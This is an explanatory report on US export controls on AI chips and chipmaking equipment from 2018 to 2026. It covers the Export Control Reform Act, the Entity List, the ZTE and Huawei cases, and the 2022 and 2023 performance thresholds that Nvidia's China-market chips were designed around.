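# US AI chip export controls across administrations: what was kept, reversed and sold, 2018 to 2026

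## How US chip export controls work, and how a policy can be kept or reversed

Export controls are rules that forbid sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. Since 2018 the United States has used them to try to keep China from getting advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. The first Trump administration, the Biden administration and the second Trump administration have all written such rules.

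On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, issued in 2023. It was one of 78 Biden-era actions he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He left the chip controls in place. In a memorandum issued the same day, the White House's *America First Trade Policy* (2025), he asked the Secretaries of State and Commerce to find and close loopholes in the export controls, with a report due by 1 April.

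One explanation for the difference is that national security policy tends to outlast elections. Shortly before the handover, the legal research group LawAI wrote, in discussing a Biden memorandum on AI and national security, that security had traditionally been a field "with a significant degree of continuity between administrations". If this is right, anyone who wants a limit on AI to survive the next president has a reason to justify it on security grounds.

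AI policy in general has become more partisan, but there is some evidence that both parties still support competing with China. *How New Issues Become Polarized* describes early cooperation on AI, when some of the nearly 150 AI bills in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022 won backing from both parties, and growing disagreement since. In January 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), then under a Republican majority, credited both the Trump and the Biden White House with taking firmer control of export policy. Two years later the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, spoke at a hearing of "an overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race", as quoted in Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026).

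Meeks, however, mentioned the consensus to complain that the second Trump administration had turned a national security tool into "a bargaining chip" in its tariff talks with China. A control can survive transfers of the presidency between parties, such as those in January 2021 and January 2025, and still be dropped in a deal made by the president who imposed it, so surviving a change of party does not make a chip rule durable for the people who rely on it.

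Trump's inauguration-day revocation order also gave his national security adviser 45 days to review every Biden national security memorandum and recommend which to rescind, so a security label did not fully protect a policy. The AI order he revoked was also partly based on security law. Biden had used it to amend a 2015 emergency order against malicious cyber activity, and Trump reported the revocation to Congress under the emergency statutes. The chip controls and the AI order therefore cannot be neatly divided into a security policy and a non-security one.

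Chip export controls also matter to people who worry about the dangers of very capable AI, because developers train the strongest models on large clusters of specialised chips. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so a government can count them, license them and sometimes refuse them, which it can hardly do with algorithms. Control over computing power is therefore one of the few working ways to decide who can build such systems. US officials draw the same connection. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, summarised the aim of the worldwide chip rule they issued in January 2025 as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving trustworthy buyers access to the best American models and the chip clusters needed to train them.

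A *safety-adjacent measure* is one that limits or monitors who can build very capable AI, whatever its stated purpose. The chip controls qualify, although officials have mostly defended them by citing China's military and America's technological lead. The 2023 executive order also qualifies because it required developers of the largest models to report to the government. A rule about copyright in training data would not qualify. Chip controls aimed at China affect who can build very capable AI but have little effect on how carefully it is built. They do not restrict American laboratories and may widen their lead.

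### The statute, the agency and the regulations

The legal basis for US chip export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Trump signed that August. It covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The law's purpose is to protect national security by restricting exports that could add significantly to another country's military potential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

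Unlike earlier export control laws, ECRA has no expiry date, so its authority stays in place unless Congress changes it. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, trace the modern peacetime system to a 1949 statute that was due to lapse in 1951 and that Congress kept renewing. From the 1970s on, Congress repeatedly let the authority run out, and presidents kept the rules in force by invoking emergency powers. The whole dual-use system ran on those powers from 1994 until 2018, apart from ten months in 2000 and 2001. A president has to renew a national emergency every year, so in that period a president could have ended the legal basis for the controls by letting the emergency lapse.

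Congress made the power to control exports permanent in ECRA, but did not write the chip controls into the act. ECRA gives authority to the president, who exercises it mainly through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), decides licence applications and investigates violations. The Reagan administration separated this work from Commerce's export promotion office in 1985, though both still report to the Commerce Secretary.

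The EAR include the Commerce Control List, which gives each item a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control, such as national security or regional stability. AI chips are described mostly by their performance, chiefly total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. Fergusson and his co-authors point out that the regulations also cover many products that are not on the list. Nearly everything of US origin is "subject to the EAR", and BIS can require a licence for an unlisted product if it objects to the buyer or the use.

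### Licences, lists and letters

The regulations separate whether an exporter needs a licence from how officials will judge the application, which is called the licence review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start by assuming they will refuse. Under "case by case" review, they weigh each application on its facts. BIS can therefore keep a licence requirement in place and still greatly change its practical effect by changing the review policy.

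In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed how it reviews licence applications to export Nvidia's H200 chip and similar products to China. Exporters still needed a licence, but officials moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when denial is not almost certain. Officials may still approve an application under a presumption of denial, as BIS explained in October 2023, though some lawyers describe such a presumption as effectively a ban.

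Under the procedure that Fergusson and colleagues described in 2021, Commerce has nine days from the registration of a licence application to act on it, for example by granting the licence, giving notice of denial or referring the application to other agencies. State, Defense and Energy may review any application. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it doesn't respond, officials assume that it has no objection. Disagreements go first to an operating committee, whose chair decides, then to a committee of assistant secretaries, which votes, and then to a board of cabinet members. Any member of that board can appeal to the president. The departments must finish their part within 90 days, but the president has no deadline. This appeal process gives the president a formal way to decide a licence personally, separate from the authority that ECRA gives the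 office.

ECRA also provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. Congress evidently did not intend licences to raise revenue, and the provision comes up whenever a president makes permission to export conditional on a payment.

Three further tools decide whom the controls reach.

Exporters need a licence to send listed items, and often other goods too, to the foreign organisations on BIS's Entity List. BIS adds organisations it judges to be involved, or at risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy. Presidents of both parties use the list freely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS added 140 Chinese and China-linked organisations in December 2024, under Biden, then 42 Chinese ones in March 2025 and 23 more that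 September, under Trump. A listed organisation can ask BIS to remove it. Because the list identifies organisations by name, a subsidiary or a newly founded company may fall outside it.

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make many of them, and a chip shipped from Taiwan to China never crosses a US border. Older rules already covered foreign goods containing more than a small share of American content. The foreign direct product rule extends US control to goods made abroad with US technology, software or tools, even if they contain no American parts. Chip factories everywhere depend on some American equipment, so the rule reaches very widely. BIS applied it to chips made for the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and later administrations have built on that version.

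An "is informed" letter is the quickest of the three tools. In it, BIS tells a single company that a particular product, customer or activity now needs a licence. *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* (Arnold & Porter, 2024) distinguishes these letters from "red flag" letters, which ask an exporter to look harder at a customer. A company that ignores an "is informed" letter breaks the law, and criminal penalties under ECRA run to $1 million and 20 years in prison for an individual. Because the letter goes to the company, BIS need not publish anything. In May 2025 BIS used these letters to tell makers of chip-design software that they needed licences for China. It lifted the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets.

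### Quick to impose, quick to withdraw

Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act when they make rules. They publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them, and defend the final rule in court if someone sues. Repealing a rule usually requires the same steps. This slow process frustrates new administrations, but it is also a large part of why ordinary regulations last.

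Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts functions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review, with two stated exceptions. ACUS, the federal Administrative Conference, described the same arrangement in the earlier export statute, under which licensing decisions were "final and unreviewable". In that statute, though, Congress added that the government should, where practicable, issue new controls in proposed form with a chance for comment.

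BIS often asks for public comments anyway, through an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and is open to comment afterwards. In November 2026 it moved quickly both to keep one control suspended and to impose another. On 5 November it filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which suspended a restriction on the subsidiaries of listed companies for another two months. The notice took effect four days later, and BIS stated in it that it had not considered the comments already received on the underlying rule. On 16 November it filed an interim final rule restricting Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. That rule was in force by 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

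*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) defines *securitization* as presenting AI as a security issue that justifies exceptional political and regulatory treatment. In export law, that treatment is largely freedom from procedural requirements, which makes it easier for a president to impose controls on China quickly or to lift them.

Some checks remain. The president must notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before amending the EAR and explain why, though neither committee can block the change. The Congressional Review Act separately requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can overturn them by passing a resolution into law. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, decided that this requirement applied even to a press release announcing that Commerce would stop enforcing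 a rule. The courts are a weaker check. The research service's lawyers thought in March 2026 that judges could still rule on whether the H200 arrangement exceeded the statutes or breached the Constitution, but they were unsure who would have standing to sue. Chip companies, the obvious candidates, have little reason to challenge a relaxation because they gain from it.

### Three layers and seven outcomes

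A control can change at three levels. The highest is the statute, which only Congress can amend, ordinarily with the president's signature. The chip thresholds are not in the statute, which is why the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Congress in 2024 to "solidify the efforts of successive administrations". The second level is the published rule, the text of the EAR, including the licence review policies. BIS can rewrite it with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The lowest level is licensing and enforcement practice, meaning which licences officials grant, which letters they send and which violations they pursue. Practice can change with an instruction to staff.

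The layers do not always change together, and observers regularly confuse them. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The research service's report of September 2025 listed the rule as rescinded, but the GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that it was still legally in effect a year after the announcement, because BIS had never published a repeal. Exporters could not easily tell which older requirements the pause covered. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to issue guidance that a 2023 licence requirement for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China remained fully in force, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

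Seven terms cover what can happen to a measure.

| Outcome | Meaning | Usual layer |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The measure stays in force and officials go on applying it | Any |
| Tightened | The government extends it to more goods, buyers or places, or judges applications more strictly | Rule or practice |
| Suspended | BIS publishes a notice that stops the measure for a stated period | Rule |
| Unenforced | The text remains law, but officials have instructions not to apply it | Practice |
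| Traded | The government withdraws or holds back the measure in return for a concession from another government | Rule or practice |
| Relaxed for payment | The government permits sales it had blocked and takes a share of the money | Rule or practice |
| Repealed | The government removes the measure from the regulations or the statute book | Rule or statute |

The terms can overlap, since "suspended" describes a legal form and "traded" describes a reason. A measure may also pass through several of them. The AI Diffusion Rule went from unenforced to mostly repealed over eighteen months, and its text did not change during the unenforced stage.

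The main measures, by president, are these:

- **Donald Trump, January 2017 to January 2021.** ECRA (August 2018); restrictions on named companies, among them Huawei; the foreign direct product rule for Huawei's chips (May 2020).
- **Joe Biden, January 2021 to January 2025.** Controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment (October 2022), with stricter versions in October 2023 and December 2024; the AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025).
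- **Donald Trump, from January 2025.** The licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip (April 2025); the letters on chip-design software (May 2025); the Affiliates Rule on subsidiaries of listed companies (September 2025); the H200 rule (January 2026); the rule on remote access to AI chips (November 2026).

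## ZTE and Huawei: restrictions on named companies since 2018

The first Trump administration began by restricting individual Chinese companies. These included ZTE and Huawei, two telecommunications equipment makers in Shenzhen that American authorities accused of breaking the US embargo on Iran. BIS cut off ZTE's access to American technology in April 2018 and restored it three months later. It restricted Huawei in May 2019 and tightened the restrictions twice in 2020, and the Biden administration kept them.

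### The ZTE ban

ZTE settled its Iran case in March 2017, admitting 380 violations of the EAR, including selling controlled American equipment to Iran and trying to hide the trade from investigators. In early 2016, a group of employees called the "Contract Data Induction Team" had removed records of the company's Iranian business. Each had signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of about $150,000 for breaking it.

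ZTE's civil and criminal penalties came to $1.19 billion. BIS suspended $300 million of its share for seven years, along with a denial order that would bar ZTE from receiving any goods, software or technology subject to the EAR. BIS could impose both if ZTE broke the terms of its probation, for instance by lying to the agency.

Within months, ZTE lied to the government, saying in two letters that it was disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. When BIS asked for details in February 2018, ZTE had not sent the promised letters of reprimand, and all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses. ZTE argued that nobody would knowingly risk a $300 million fine and a ban to protect a few bonuses, and asked for time to finish an internal inquiry.

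In its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, BIS answered that ZTE had taken equally unwise risks before. It also reasoned that ZTE had already paid $892 million and was still not truthful, so another $300 million was unlikely to reform it. BIS therefore imposed the ban on 15 April. It was to run until 13 March 2025, according to the law firm Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018).

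American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of the components in ZTE's products, according to International Trade Insights (2018). Less than four weeks after the order, ZTE told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased (Fox Business, *China's ZTE Corp says main business operations cease due to US ban*, 2018).

On 13 May, Trump tweeted that he and Xi Jinping, China's leader, were working to get ZTE back into business, and that he had instructed the Commerce Department to "get it done" (Fortune, 2018). His reason was "Too many jobs in China lost", and he did not suggest that ZTE had become more honest. Four hours later, he tweeted about the trade deal he was trying to reach with China (Trump, *Tweets of May 13, 2018*).

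On 8 June BIS approved a new settlement. ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion within 60 days and to place another $400 million with an American bank, which it would forfeit if it broke the terms of a new ten-year probation. With the $361 million it had paid in 2017, the total civil penalty came to $1.761 billion. ZTE also had to overhaul its management, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate passes defense bill with measure that would kill Trump's ZTE deal* (2018).

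In April 2018 BIS argued that a further fine would not change ZTE, but in June it accepted a much larger one, backed by a suspended ten-year ban. After ZTE paid, BIS lifted the April ban on 13 July through its *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018).

The reversal was at least partly a trade with Beijing. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump's deal with China's ZTE untouched* (2018) described ZTE's survival as a key Chinese demand in the wider trade dispute. The $1 billion was a penalty for past violations, whereas the payments Trump negotiated over Nvidia's chips in his second term gave the government a share of future sales.

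The Republican senators Tom Cotton and Marco Rubio and the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen tried to restore the ban by adding an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate passed the bill by 85 votes to 10 (Good Morning America, *Senate votes overwhelmingly to reverse White House deal with Chinese telecom ZTE*). The bill also covered $716 billion of military spending, so the margin probably overstates support for the ban itself.

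The House bill banned only government purchases of ZTE products. The White House lobbied heavily against the Senate's version, according to *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China's ZTE* (2018), and on 19 July negotiators from the two chambers dropped it. Rubio said that they "had to cave" on ZTE to win stronger government powers to review foreign investments, as MeriTalk (2018) reported. He then voted against the annual defence act for the first time in his career.

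The final act kept the ban on federal use of ZTE products but dropped the ban on US exports to the company. It also contained ECRA, which made BIS's powers permanent.

### Huawei and the chips made in Taiwan

BIS used a different tool against Huawei, adding the company and 68 affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites a federal indictment that charged Huawei with 13 offences, including the supply of American goods and services to Iran without a licence. In a Commerce Department statement (2019), the Commerce Secretary said BIS had acted "with the support of the President".

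Suppliers now needed a licence to send Huawei anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. The agency listed 46 more affiliates in August 2019 and 38 more a year later, bringing the total to 153 companies, including Huawei.

Within a week BIS made a large exception to the restrictions by issuing a temporary general licence, which let companies maintain existing Huawei networks and phones and share information about security flaws without applying individually. BIS kept extending the licence until August 2020, partly because American customers depended on it. An association of rural wireless companies said that as many as a quarter of rural carriers in the United States were using Huawei equipment.

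BIS said the licence gave customers time to find other suppliers. When it let the licence expire, in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), it made permanent only the permission for security research.

The listing also left out chips that Huawei designed itself and had made abroad. If HiSilicon, a listed Huawei subsidiary, designed an ordinary phone processor with no American parts and paid a factory in Taiwan to make it, the factory could deliver it without a BIS license. An older direct product rule covered only certain sensitive categories of foreign goods, such as those that BIS controlled for national security reasons.

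BIS closed this gap in May 2020 with an interim final rule, *Export Administration Regulations* (2020). The rule brings the Taiwanese chip under US control in these steps:

1. The factory makes and tests chips with specialised machines. Some of these machines are themselves products of American technology or software, wherever their manufacturers built them.
2. BIS treats such a machine as a "major component" of the factory if it is essential to making the chip. Testing equipment counts, so a factory can fall under the rule because of a single machine.
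3. The chip is then the "direct product" of a factory that depends on American technology.
4. If Huawei or a listed affiliate produced the design, and the factory knows that the chip is going to one of them, the chip is subject to the EAR.
5. The factory needs a licence from BIS to deliver the chip, and a presumption of denial applies.

The rule also covered chip designs that Huawei had made with specified American design software. Factories that had begun making chips for Huawei before 15 May could ship them until 14 September.

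Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. BIS learned of this gap from public comments on the rule. The gap also put sellers of American chips at a disadvantage, because they needed licences and their foreign competitors did not. In August 2020 BIS dropped the condition about the design. The rule then applied to any chip from such a factory that a listed Huawei company bought, received or used, or that was to go into a Huawei product.

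An industry association asked BIS to exempt older types of chip that the association considered much less critical to security. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction, but it introduced case-by-case review for foreign-made items that could support only telecommunications below 5G.

### SMIC and the first change of party

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, was a possible alternative to the Taiwanese factories. BIS put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List on 18 December 2020, a month before Trump left office. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which links civilian industry to the armed forces, and evidence of SMIC's dealings with military companies.

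The SMIC restrictions were much weaker than Huawei's. The presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely required" to make the most advanced chips, those at 10 nanometres or below. BIS reviewed everything else case by case. A supplier whose machine could make both advanced and older chips could argue that the presumption did not apply. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had warned that this approach risked producing "few, if any, restrictions on SMIC", as he recalled in the committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024).

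The Biden administration kept both listings and the foreign direct product rule for Huawei, but BIS continued to license a great deal of trade. In October 2021 the committee released official figures for 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021. In that period BIS approved 113 licences for Huawei's suppliers, worth $61 billion, and 188 for SMIC's, worth nearly $42 billion (Free Malaysia Today, *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods*, 2021). It granted 69 per cent of the Huawei applications and more than 90 per cent of the SMIC applications.

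These figures cover the last ten weeks of Trump's term and the first thirteen of Biden's, so they do not show which president was more lenient. They also count the sales that licences allow, which can be well above what companies ship. BIS warned that the numbers could mislead because they showed "an arbitrary snapshot in time", according to the law firm Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021). Still, BIS approved more than two-thirds of applications for a company whose entry on the list carried a presumption of denial. The exception for technology below 5G may partly explain the approval rate.

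Republicans in Congress objected to the approvals. In a March 2023 letter, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) complained that Huawei could "still buy significant amounts of U.S. technology" and pointed to a report that BIS had allowed the company to buy chips for video screens in cars. The committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, said officials were denying few, if any, applications.

Biden's officials became stricter in 2024. They revoked eight Huawei licences in the first half of the year, affecting companies including Intel and Qualcomm (Taipei Times, 2024). The approvals that Commerce described to McCaul that summer included exercise equipment, office furniture and simple components for consumer goods, according to The Fiji Times' *Biden revoked 8 licenses for China's Huawei in 2024, document shows* (2024).

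Huawei's listing had remained in force, but its suppliers' prospects had changed greatly. In October 2022 the administration restricted chipmaking equipment for China more generally, but two years later the House committee was still asking BIS to expand SMIC's listing.

### The 2025 guidance on Ascend chips

The second Trump administration extended the pressure from Huawei's suppliers to its customers. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend processors, which compete with Nvidia's AI chips. The guidance relies on General Prohibition 10 of the EAR. As the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explained, this provision forbids people to buy, sell, use, store, finance or service an item that is subject to the EAR if they know that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it.

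BIS presumes that the prohibition applies to three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It reasons that Chinese companies probably designed them with American software or made them on equipment derived from American technology. Because Huawei is on the Entity List, the 2020 rule required a licence to make them, and probably no one had one. A customer who knows this and uses the chips may also be breaking US law.

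Another law firm, Akin, wrote in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) that BIS expects a cautious buyer to confirm with the supplier that BIS authorised both the transfer of production technology to the factory and the delivery of the finished chip. BIS said it would not pursue people who obtained a chip only to test its capabilities.

In 2020 BIS claimed authority over a factory in Taiwan because it used American tools. Under the 2025 guidance, the same argument could apply to a data centre in a third country that runs on chips from a factory in China. The United States can do little to enforce this inside China, so the guidance probably matters most to foreign buyers who also do business with American companies. Because the guidance is an interpretation of existing rules, BIS could easily withdraw it.

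Huawei's restrictions still had gaps in late 2026, because the Affiliates Rule on subsidiaries of listed companies remained suspended.

### Why the two cases ended differently

The two restrictions had different legal forms. The ZTE ban punished the company for breaking a settlement, so it could end once ZTE had paid. One acting assistant secretary signed the order lifting it. Huawei's listing rests on a judgement about risk, and BIS never named a sum that Huawei could pay to be removed. A committee drawn from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can list a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. This makes removal harder for officials, but less so for a president, who is in charge of all these departments.

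The government's view of the danger does not explain well why it treated the two companies differently. It accused both of offences involving Iran, and ZTE had already admitted its offences. In June 2020 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, identified both companies as national security threats. By then ZTE had been free to buy American components for almost two years.

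Trump's dealings with Xi clearly decided the ZTE case, but they did not lead to the same result for Huawei. After discussing Huawei with Xi in Osaka in June 2019, Trump said that American companies could go on selling to it. Less than two months later, BIS listed 46 more Huawei affiliates.

Members of both parties in Congress wanted to be tough on both companies. They failed to restore the ZTE ban because the president opposed them and they wanted other parts of the defence bill. With Huawei, they had no presidential decision to overturn and could press BIS with letters and published licence figures. This pressure may have contributed to the 2024 revocations, although BIS was also responding to Huawei's recovery as a competitor.

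The severity of the restrictions probably mattered too. The ban stopped ZTE's main operations within weeks, which gave Xi an urgent reason to ask for help and Trump something valuable to offer. Huawei's listing was easier to adjust. Without removing the company from the list, officials could issue a temporary licence for rural networks, approve billions of dollars in sales, and later revoke some of the approvals. American suppliers who held licences also had less reason to lobby against the listing.

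## The October 2022 controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment

The restrictions on ZTE, Huawei and SMIC applied to named companies. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring a licence for sales to any buyer in China of the most powerful AI chips and many of the machines that make them. The second Trump administration kept nearly all of these rules and tightened some, which is the best evidence that chip controls can survive a change of party. Part of the policy predated Biden, as the first Trump administration had worked to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

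### Trump, the Netherlands and ASML

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on a chip. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to send one to a customer in China. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Trump administration had then lobbied hard to stop the delivery. Mike Pompeo, the Secretary of State, raised the issue with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and when Rutte visited Washington in July 2019 the White House gave him an intelligence report on what China might gain from the technology. The licence ran out that summer, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

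American officials had to ask because they could not forbid the sale. The United States claims authority over most foreign products going to China only if American parts make up more than 25 per cent of their value. According to Reuters, the Commerce Department checked ASML's machine and found that it did not meet this threshold.

Biden's officials pressed the Dutch on the same point from early 2021, and ASML has said it has never shipped one of these machines to China.

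### What BIS did in October 2022

BIS gave mostly military reasons for the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, and improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS argued that AI made all of these activities more effective, and noted that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. It did not cite the safety of AI systems themselves as a reason.

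BIS added entry 3A090 to the Commerce Control List for processors above a performance threshold, and a companion entry for computers containing them. Exporters needed a licence to send either to China, and most applications faced a presumption of denial. A new foreign direct product rule extended the requirement to chips made abroad with American technology. BIS had taken a similar approach to Huawei in 2020.

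BIS added a control on goods for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined as systems of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second, at 64-bit precision) within 41,600 cubic feet or less. It also applied a stricter foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii and the National University of Defense Technology.

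The chipmaking part had three elements:

- **Machines.** Exporters needed a licence to send China certain advanced tools, such as equipment for depositing very thin layers of metal on a wafer.
- **Factories.** Suppliers needed a licence to send anything subject to the EAR to a Chinese factory if they knew that it made advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant roughly the 14- and 16-nanometre generations and anything finer. BIS set separate limits for memory chips.
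- **People.** American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to help such factories, even with goods that were not subject to the EAR.

The rule on Americans' work in China had an unusual legal basis. ECRA directs BIS to control Americans' support for nuclear, chemical and missile programmes. BIS reasoned that military-civil fusion made it hard to tell which Chinese factories served those programmes, so it told Americans that work on any advanced chip in China might support them. One company pointed out in a public comment that no ally had told its own citizens anything similar.

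BIS made an exception to the presumption of denial for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or a friendly country, and would review license applications for them case by case. This mattered most to Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan, all of which ran large factories in China.

BIS issued the controls as an interim final rule, and those on chipmaking machines took effect the day the rule was released. BIS received 43 comments, including a complaint that officials had not seemed ready to advise the public on the rule. A year later, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile machines and parts.

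### How BIS measures a chip

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 for computing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule included the data-transfer condition because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips constantly pass results to each other.

In October 2023 BIS named the score total processing performance and set out how to calculate it:

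TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions. AI training consists mostly of these operations. BIS doubles the number because manufacturers' datasheets count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the figure on the datasheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Multiplying by it lets BIS compare a chip that does many rough calculations with one that does fewer precise ones. If a chip can work at several precisions, the highest result counts.

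Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. Its link speed of 600 gigabytes a second is exactly at the limit. This suggests that officials chose the limits with the A100 in mind. BIS had already told Nvidia by letter in August 2022 that the A100 and its successor, the H100, needed licences for export to China.

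The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. For the H20, a later chip for the Chinese market, *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) reports about 148 trillion, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Performance density | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
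|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

### The H800 and the revision of October 2023

Nvidia made the H800 for China by cutting the speed of the H100's links to other chips from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, without changing its computing power. The H800 scored more than three times the limit for computing power but needed no licence, because its links were slower than the controls' threshold. Nvidia had done the same with the A100, selling a slower-linked version as the A800.

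Slower links leave chips idle while data moves between them, but engineers can reduce the idle time by reorganising the work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3, a model close to the best American ones of the time, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It closed this gap by dropping the link test, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. The H800 and A800 immediately came under control.

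Removing the link test created another possible way around the rule, since a buyer could replace one large chip with several smaller ones that each scored below 4,800. BIS therefore added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The area counts only silicon made with modern, non-flat transistors. If Nvidia split an H100 into four smaller chips, each would have a TPP of about 4,000, below the main limit, but its performance density would still be 19.4.

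BIS then divided chips into two tiers:

- **The upper tier** covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Data-centre chips in this tier need a licence, and applications for China face a presumption of denial.
- **The lower tier** covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. An exporter could send these to China without a licence after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for any objection.

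Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the thresholds of both tiers. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the lower tier's limit of 2,400. The lower tier also covers chips with a TPP above 1,600 if their performance density is 3.2 or higher, but the H20's is 2.9.

Nvidia kept the H20 outside the controls by cutting most of the computing power that BIS measured and keeping features that BIS did not measure. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed, but it matches the H100's link speed and has more memory bandwidth and more fast memory, with 96 gigabytes against 80 in the standard H100. Those features matter a great deal for running a finished model, when the chip spends much of its time fetching data. On an index of useful computing that *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* projects from published specifications, the H20 scores 0.75 and Huawei's Ascend 910B scores 0.51.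 In April 2025, the second Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20.

The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement for upper-tier chips to a much larger group of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because BIS feared that buyers there would pass the chips on. Applications for these countries normally had a presumption of approval, unless the buyer's parent company was in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

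BIS's reasoning also changed. In 2022 it wrote mainly about supercomputers and their military uses. In 2023 it wrote about "frontier" AI models, which could help design weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyber attacks. People who worry about very capable AI have similar fears, but BIS limited its concern to models in Chinese hands.

### Equipment controls and the allies

Many companies told BIS that US controls alone would fail, because Chinese factories could buy from Japanese or Dutch toolmakers and foreign firms would design American parts out of their products. BIS answered that it could not wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of some forty countries that agrees on lists of military and dual-use goods. It said it was acting in anticipation of a common list.

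The United States got some of what it wanted by negotiation. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict their own exports of chipmaking equipment. The Japanese rules took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September.

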